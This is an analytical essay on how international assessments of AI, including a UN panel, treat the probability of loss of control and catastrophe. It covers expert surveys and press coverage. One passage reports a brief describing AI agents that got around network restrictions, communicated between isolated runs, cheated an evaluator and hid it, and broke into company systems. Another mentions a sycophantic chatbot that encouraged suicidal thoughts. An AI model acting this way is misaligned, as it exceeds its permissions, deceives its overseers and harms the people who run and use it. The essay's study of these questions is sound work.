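The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report within four months of that meeting. It aimed to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, and adopted the idea of an evidence dilemma from Bengio's other report, which it cited. The panel did not define a likelihood scale or estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

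The panel did write that the risk of losing control of one or more AI systems "grows significantly" as AI systems get more freedom to act. It also wrote that AI systems' growing role in AI research makes loss of control more likely, because people find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them. Readers can learn from these statements that the probability is rising, but not where it started or how far it has risen. The statements are consistent with an increase from 0.1% to 0.3% and with one from 10% to 30%.

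Under the IPCC's guidance, authors who know the direction of a change but not its size should state their confidence in the direction if they can, and otherwise rate the evidence and agreement. The UN panel did neither when it wrote "grows significantly", so readers can't tell whether the phrase reflects a well-established result or the panel's best guess.

The panel was more willing to use numbers elsewhere. It reported that the best score on the FrontierMath test had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The 2026 score is already above the 75% that the median expert predicted for 2030 in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, although the two figures may not cover the same set of problems.

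In its chapter on the economy, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quoted a large expert elicitation as a reference point, because published forecasts of AI's economic effects differed by a factor of ten or more. Economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters taking part in the elicitation forecast US productivity growth. The economists' median forecast was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI progress is rapid. The experts disagreed mostly about how the economy would respond to AI, and much less about whether AI would advance.

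So the panel did not regard wide disagreement as a reason to leave out elicited numbers. It could have presented the published estimates of the probability of catastrophe in the same way, with a median, a spread and an explanation of why experts differ. The panel did not say why it treated the two subjects differently. One good reason to do so is that economists measure productivity every year, so anyone will be able to check the 2030 forecast.

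The UN panel listed productivity, jobs and the use of AI to create pandemics among the topics on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, but it didn't list loss of control. The panel offered these topics only as examples, so it may not have meant anything by the omission. Still, a reader could wrongly conclude that the science of loss of control is more settled than the science of productivity.

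### The UN panel's brief on loss of control

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It describes what AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks did between May and July. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

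The brief does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel said it did not predict such an event or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

The lack of a reliable estimate for a risk is compatible with a probability of 0.1% and with one of 40%. A busy official who reads that scientists can't estimate a risk may make the common mistake of concluding that it is small. But an official who is already worried can't cite the uncertainty as evidence that the risk is large, either.

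The brief also gives a reason for giving no probability. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes it as stating that "no reliable estimate" is available of how likely outcomes such as human extinction are. The International AI Safety Report contains nothing this explicit about published estimates. The statement suggests that Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, and the other members doubted the quality of the estimates. But the panel wrote it more than two years after the Interim Report, so it can't establish why that edition gave no probability.

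According to the same article, the brief describes experts as divided between those who find such outcomes "plausible" and those who dismiss them as "highly unlikely". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could call it both plausible, because 2% is far too high to ignore, and highly unlikely, because it will probably not happen. This overlap makes the brief's two groups even harder to turn into numbers than the Report's three.

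The UN panel also defined loss of control differently, as a situation in which people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter because it requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. An AI system that people can stop only half the time would meet the UN definition but not necessarily the Report's. Loss of control is therefore at least as probable under the UN definition, and a future estimate for one definition would not apply to the other.

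In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, Bengio named three conditions that together could cause people to lose control of an AI system: its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. These conditions match the three factors in the 2026 Report's analysis. He said that a real system had met all three that summer. The incident shows that the factors can occur together outside a laboratory, at least in a breach that people were able to stop. It doesn't show how often they will, or whether people could stop a more capable system. An author on the climate panel might raise the evidence rating from "limited" to "medium" because of the incident, but still rate agreement as "low".

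Coverage of the brief shows how differently its language can be interpreted. The day after it came out, the Deccan Chronicle ran an AFP article, *Facts Over Fear* (2026), under a headline that the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. Two weeks later, Tucker and colleagues complained that the brief relied on a contested story about catastrophic risk. The headline may have reflected what panel members said at the time rather than the brief. Still, a stated probability range would have made it harder to present the panel as both calming and alarmist.

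### The three bodies compared

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | governments, which go through the summary line by line | its 40 members, by "broad consensus", with no UN review | the chair, after comments from government nominees and others |
| Scale | five levels of confidence and seven main likelihood terms | none | none |
| How it shows disagreement | ratings of agreement, and descriptions of differing views where needed | camps of experts in the brief, and a notice that members need not endorse every point | camps of experts, and signed notes in the Interim Report |

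The UN panel had full discretion over the content of its report and still gave no probability of catastrophe. This is further evidence that assessments of AI omit such numbers for reasons other than a government veto.

Bengio's preferences might explain the similarity between the two AI bodies, since he helps lead both. But he has less power at the UN, where he is one of two co-chairs and 40 members had to agree broadly on its report. Most of those members had no part in choosing the Report's wording in 2024. They may have reached a similar position because they faced the same thin evidence, or because they followed the example of the Report their co-chair had already published.

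The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The panel could adopt confidence ratings by then without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe. For loss of control, it might report only "limited evidence, low agreement", but readers could then see whether either rating changed from year to year.

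## How critics on both sides judged the reports

Most published criticism of the three editions concerns their tone, their choice of risks or their lack of policy advice. No named critic seems to have made the missing probability of catastrophe a main complaint about any of them. Some of the criticism is still relevant to that omission, because it concerns how much weight to give dangers that nobody can measure.

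### Comments on the missing probability

The comment closest to a request for a probability came from a supporter, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology. In a statement PR Newswire published for the launch of the 2026 Report, he called the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps", and wanted governments to close those gaps. He was not asking for the chance of catastrophe, since a "quantitative benchmark" could as easily be a test score or a limit on acceptable risk as a probability. But his statement suggests that the Indian government, which hosted the summit, had no general objection to numbers.

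*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is sceptical of AI's "existential" risks, which it calls speculative. It argues that the first risk analyses of nuclear systems, during the Cold War, settled how much risk society would accept from them, and that nobody has reached a similar agreement for AI. Instead, it says, AI companies and safety organisations have promoted risk tolerances skewed by these speculative risks and by a supposed arms race. The paper directs this criticism at those companies and organisations rather than at the Report's writers, but it also gives a reason to want probabilities in the Report. If a society decided to tolerate a one-in-a-million chance per year of a serious accident, a regulator could enforce that limit only by estimating whether a system exceeded it. So someone who distrusts talk of extinction may still want explicit probabilities, at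 least for risks that people can estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known opponents of extinction forecasts, had less reason to complain, because the 2025 Report contained none of the numbers they objected to. Their essay on such forecasts was subtitled "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". Both contributed to the 2025 Report, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs.

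Bengio came closest to a public reply in an Associated Press interview carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). He said that the experts disagreed about future scenarios, some "very beneficial" and some "terrifying", and that "nobody has a crystal ball". He wanted policymakers and the public to "take stock of that uncertainty". He was explaining the disagreement rather than the absence of a probability, and his remark would be a poor argument against giving one. People use probabilities because the future is uncertain, and publishing a spread of estimates is one way to take stock of that uncertainty.

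### Whether speculative dangers get too much room

Ciarán Seoighe had called the Interim Report's tone too negative. The clearest other complaint about alarmism came from an AI researcher commenting on an online forum, who said that every statement in the 2025 Report was technically correct but that the overall impression was more alarming than the evidence justified. The researcher gave as an example the phrase "impending risk" in the passage on the evidence dilemma. The researcher also criticised the sources on loss of control, including a paper arguing that making AI models larger would probably produce artificial general intelligence, and cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts doubted that this would be enough.

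The complaint about "impending risk" is partly fair, because the phrase suggests that the danger is already approaching. But in the same passage, the writers warned that early measures might prove unnecessary. The complaint about sources is more serious, since the writers had promised to cite only high-quality work. Still, they did not adopt the paper's conclusion, and reported that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Citing a weak source for one side of a disputed question is a flaw, but it does not show that they exaggerated the likelihood of catastrophe.

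The number of topics is a rough measure of how much space the reports gave to speculative dangers. *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, a set of slides by Knott from Victoria University of Wellington, lists 13 risks from that edition, including loss of control. The 2026 edition covers eight, Stephen Clare explained on The AI Policy Podcast. It dropped six of the 13 as separate topics, including bias and privacy, and added risks to human autonomy. Loss of control therefore went from one topic in 13 to one in eight.

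This is a crude measure, because some topics get more pages and prominence than others. But most of the remaining topics include harms people already experience, such as scams, cyberattacks and false answers from chatbots. Clare said that reports of incidents involving fake content had risen sharply in 2025, although systematic statistics on how common such content is were still rare. The text therefore supports the narrower complaint that the 2026 edition gave less attention to several present harms, but not the claim that speculative dangers dominate the series.

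In May 2024, Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* quoted Marietje Schaake of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center as welcoming the Interim Report while urging leaders to reduce "present day harms such as bias, disinformation and national security risks" and prepare for later ones. By 2026, the Report no longer had a separate section on bias. Bengio defended the narrower scope by saying it would complement the UN panel's work. That division of labour is reasonable, but people who read only the Report get an incomplete picture of AI's risks.

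In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues credited the UK-led project with accomplishing a great deal in a short time, but criticised its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. The organisers later addressed the last two points by inviting more outside reviewers and continuing the series, but they narrowed the scope further.

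Bengio's description of the project gives some support to critics of its tone. In his blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, he wrote that the project looks at what AI might do to the world if governments and the public "fail to deepen their collaboration on AI safety". A study of what could happen if cooperation fails will sound grimmer than a forecast of what is most likely to happen. A probability calculated under that assumption would presumably be higher too, so anyone who quoted it without the assumption would exaggerate the danger.

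Bengio answered the charge of speculation in February 2026, telling Transformer that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people could not be "in total denial" now that researchers were seeing empirical evidence of deception and cheating by AI models. Later that month, at the India summit, he named autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Agents can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, all of which leaves people with less oversight.

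The break-ins by AI agents that summer strengthened his reply, because the individual ingredients of loss of control are now hard to call speculative. But the reply doesn't establish how likely those ingredients are to combine into a catastrophe, which is what sceptics doubt most.

### Whether "likely" and "implausible" deserve equal standing

The first two editions mentioned experts who considered loss of control likely in the same sentence as experts who found it implausible. Sceptics could object that this makes a fringe opinion look mainstream, and worried researchers could object that it makes complacency look mainstream. No named critic seems to have developed either objection in print, but surveys can partly test both.

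In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 16.2% under the first wording of the question. If a third of the respondents had answered 50% or more, then even with everyone else at zero, the mean would have been at least

1/3 × 50% ≈ 16.7%

So fewer than a third of respondents can have thought the outcome at least as likely as not. The wording that mentioned people's inability to control AI produced a mean of 19.4%, so by the same reasoning at most about 39% can have thought so, still a minority.

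People who work on the risk full-time are more worried. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Even in this highly selected group, most people put the chance at 25% or lower, so they did not consider the outcome likely in the ordinary sense.

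The sceptics' objection is therefore partly right, because readers of "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely" could imagine two camps of similar size, and in the surveys fewer people consider extinction likely than that would suggest. The worried researchers' objection is also partly right, because the sentence doesn't show that between 41% and 51% of the AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more.

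These figures can't show how many experts belong to each camp the Report describes, because loss of control need not end in extinction. Nobody seems to have surveyed experts on how likely loss of control is in the next several years.

Gregory Allen, who hosts the podcast on which Clare appeared, defended listing divided opinions when he discussed the four scenarios for AI progress. He pointed out that each scenario has believers whom the field takes seriously. That is a good reason to mention every view, but it doesn't show how many people hold each one or how strong their reasons are.

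### Whether the neutral wording gives governments a reason to wait

The people most worried about AI published fairly warm reactions, although they might have objected that the neutral wording hid how many specialists fear catastrophe. One forum writer who summarised the Interim Report in May 2024 considered it about as close to a statement of expert consensus as anyone was likely to get. No AI safety organisation seems to have published a detailed argument that the wording encourages delay.

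Knott made the sharpest complaint about timidity, which concerned the 2025 Report's policy neutrality. He praised its treatment of the science and engineering but said that it missed opportunities to give governments concrete advice. After listing the expertise, resources and information that the Report says evaluators need, he added, "Okay, so ask for these things!" He wanted governments to enforce transparency laws, pass new ones where necessary, and train and fund the agencies that enforce them. He repeated the sentence about the three camps without objecting to it or asking for a probability.

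Bengio had already explained the report's neutrality to the Associated Press, saying that it aimed to present the scientific literature "in a way that's digestible by policymakers", not to "propose a particular way to evaluate systems". Knott's description is accurate, since the report contains no recommendations. But governments had ruled those out at Bletchley, so his criticism applies more to the mandate than to the writers.

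Knott also joked that it was perhaps unsurprising that the Paris summit's communiqué didn't mention the Report. Recommendations, or a probability of catastrophe, probably wouldn't have helped much there, since the United States and the UK refused to sign the declaration anyway.

Bengio and his colleagues have repeatedly argued that uncertainty does not justify waiting. At the 2026 launch, Bengio said that governments and businesses would be wise to prepare for all the plausible scenarios. He told Transformer that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage the risks, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Casper thought that the 283 expressions of uncertainty he and Clare counted in the text might be a reason to apply the precautionary principle.

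Casper also argued on The AI Policy Podcast that uncertainty about AI systems is one-sided, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a system could do after release. His example was a version of ChatGPT from spring 2025, which agreed with users so readily that it sometimes encouraged suicidal thoughts or delusions. OpenAI had not caught the problem before release.

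The argument is sound for a single system's worst behaviour, but it doesn't follow that people underestimate the probability of catastrophe. That probability also depends on whether anyone gives the system dangerous access and whether defences work, and people could overestimate or underestimate either of these.

In the same conversation, Allen cited a warning by Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, that the smoking gun might be a mushroom cloud, to explain why waiting for conclusive evidence can be dangerous. He acknowledged that the intelligence behind it, about weapons of mass destruction, had been wrong. The example therefore supports both sides of the evidence dilemma. Clare added that Carina Prunkl, the other lead writer, would object to the word "dilemma", because governments can pay for better evidence in the meantime.

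The Report's warnings about delay give little support to a government that wants to wait. Critics have a stronger case against the 2026 executive summary, which no longer mentions that some experts consider loss of control likely. It is unknown whether that omission made any government less willing to act.

### From disagreement to "running amok"

In May 2024, journalists mostly covered the Interim Report as a story about disagreement. A Canadian Press article on the website of the Canadian radio station CJME began by saying that experts "can't agree on the risk the technology poses". Computer Weekly put the disagreement in its headline. *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, described the report as an attempt to reach a shared international understanding and gave no verdict on the risks.

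Eight months later, the tone of the coverage was different. WSLS, a US television station, ran the Associated Press story on its website under a fairly mild headline, *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks, experts say* (2025), but the story opened with a warning of "extreme new risks, such as fueling widespread job losses, enabling terrorism or running amok". It also mentioned recent AI warnings from the Vatican and the group behind the Doomsday Clock. It reported that the experts disagreed about the future, but not that some of them considered loss of control implausible.

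Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, opened with the possibility of "humanity losing control of its own creation" and explained two paragraphs later that experts differed on how likely or imminent the worst outcomes were. Free Malaysia Today's headline, *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), did not mention this disagreement. A photo caption in the same article claimed that the Report "pushed for tighter regulations", although the Report made no policy recommendations.

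The material had hardly changed. The Interim Report's "no consensus" sentence named large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control, and the Associated Press and Information Age opened with the same three dangers. Between the two editions, the writers had changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" and added evidence on hacking and biological weapons. That evidence may explain part of the shift in coverage. But journalists could also get a story about either expert disagreement or disaster from the same passage, depending on which part they put first.

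Coverage of the 2026 Report shifted towards the speed of AI progress and the weakness of safeguards. BetaKit's headline was "Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains", and the headline from Heise, a German technology publisher, included, in translation, "Existing AI safety practices are insufficient". Heise gave loss of control half a sentence, writing that the risk "still exists", and left out the finding that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. Computer Weekly added a warning from outside the Report, by Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, that a rapid roll-out of AI could cause "civil unrest".

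Lawyers writing for clients kept more of the original meaning. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control "vary widely". These few articles can't show how the press as a whole covered any edition.

### How the press might have reported a number

If the Report had given a single probability of catastrophe, many of these articles would probably have opened with it. Journalists readily repeat the Report's figures. Heise, for example, reported that 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that usage was above 50% in some countries and below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

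A probability would also have been easy to attribute to the wrong source. The Associated Press described the 2025 Report as "backed by 30 countries including the U.S. and China". If the Report had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, a headline could easily have attributed that figure to the 30 countries, although no government had endorsed the findings.

Even accurate reporting could have given readers very different impressions. An editor could have based any of these invented headlines on the first question in the 2023 survey:

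- "Typical AI researcher sees 95% chance that humanity avoids AI disaster"
- "AI researchers put average risk of catastrophe at 16%"
- "AI poses a one-in-20 threat to humanity, typical researcher says"

The first and third use the same median. Few news stories have room for the details a reader would need to reconcile all three.

This is an argument against printing one number without explanation. But the phrase "running amok" still appeared when the number was left out, and readers of that article had no figure to compare it with. Some would have imagined a far higher chance of catastrophe than the typical AI researcher did. A published range might have calmed those readers and worried others who had assumed the danger was negligible, provided journalists reported both ends.
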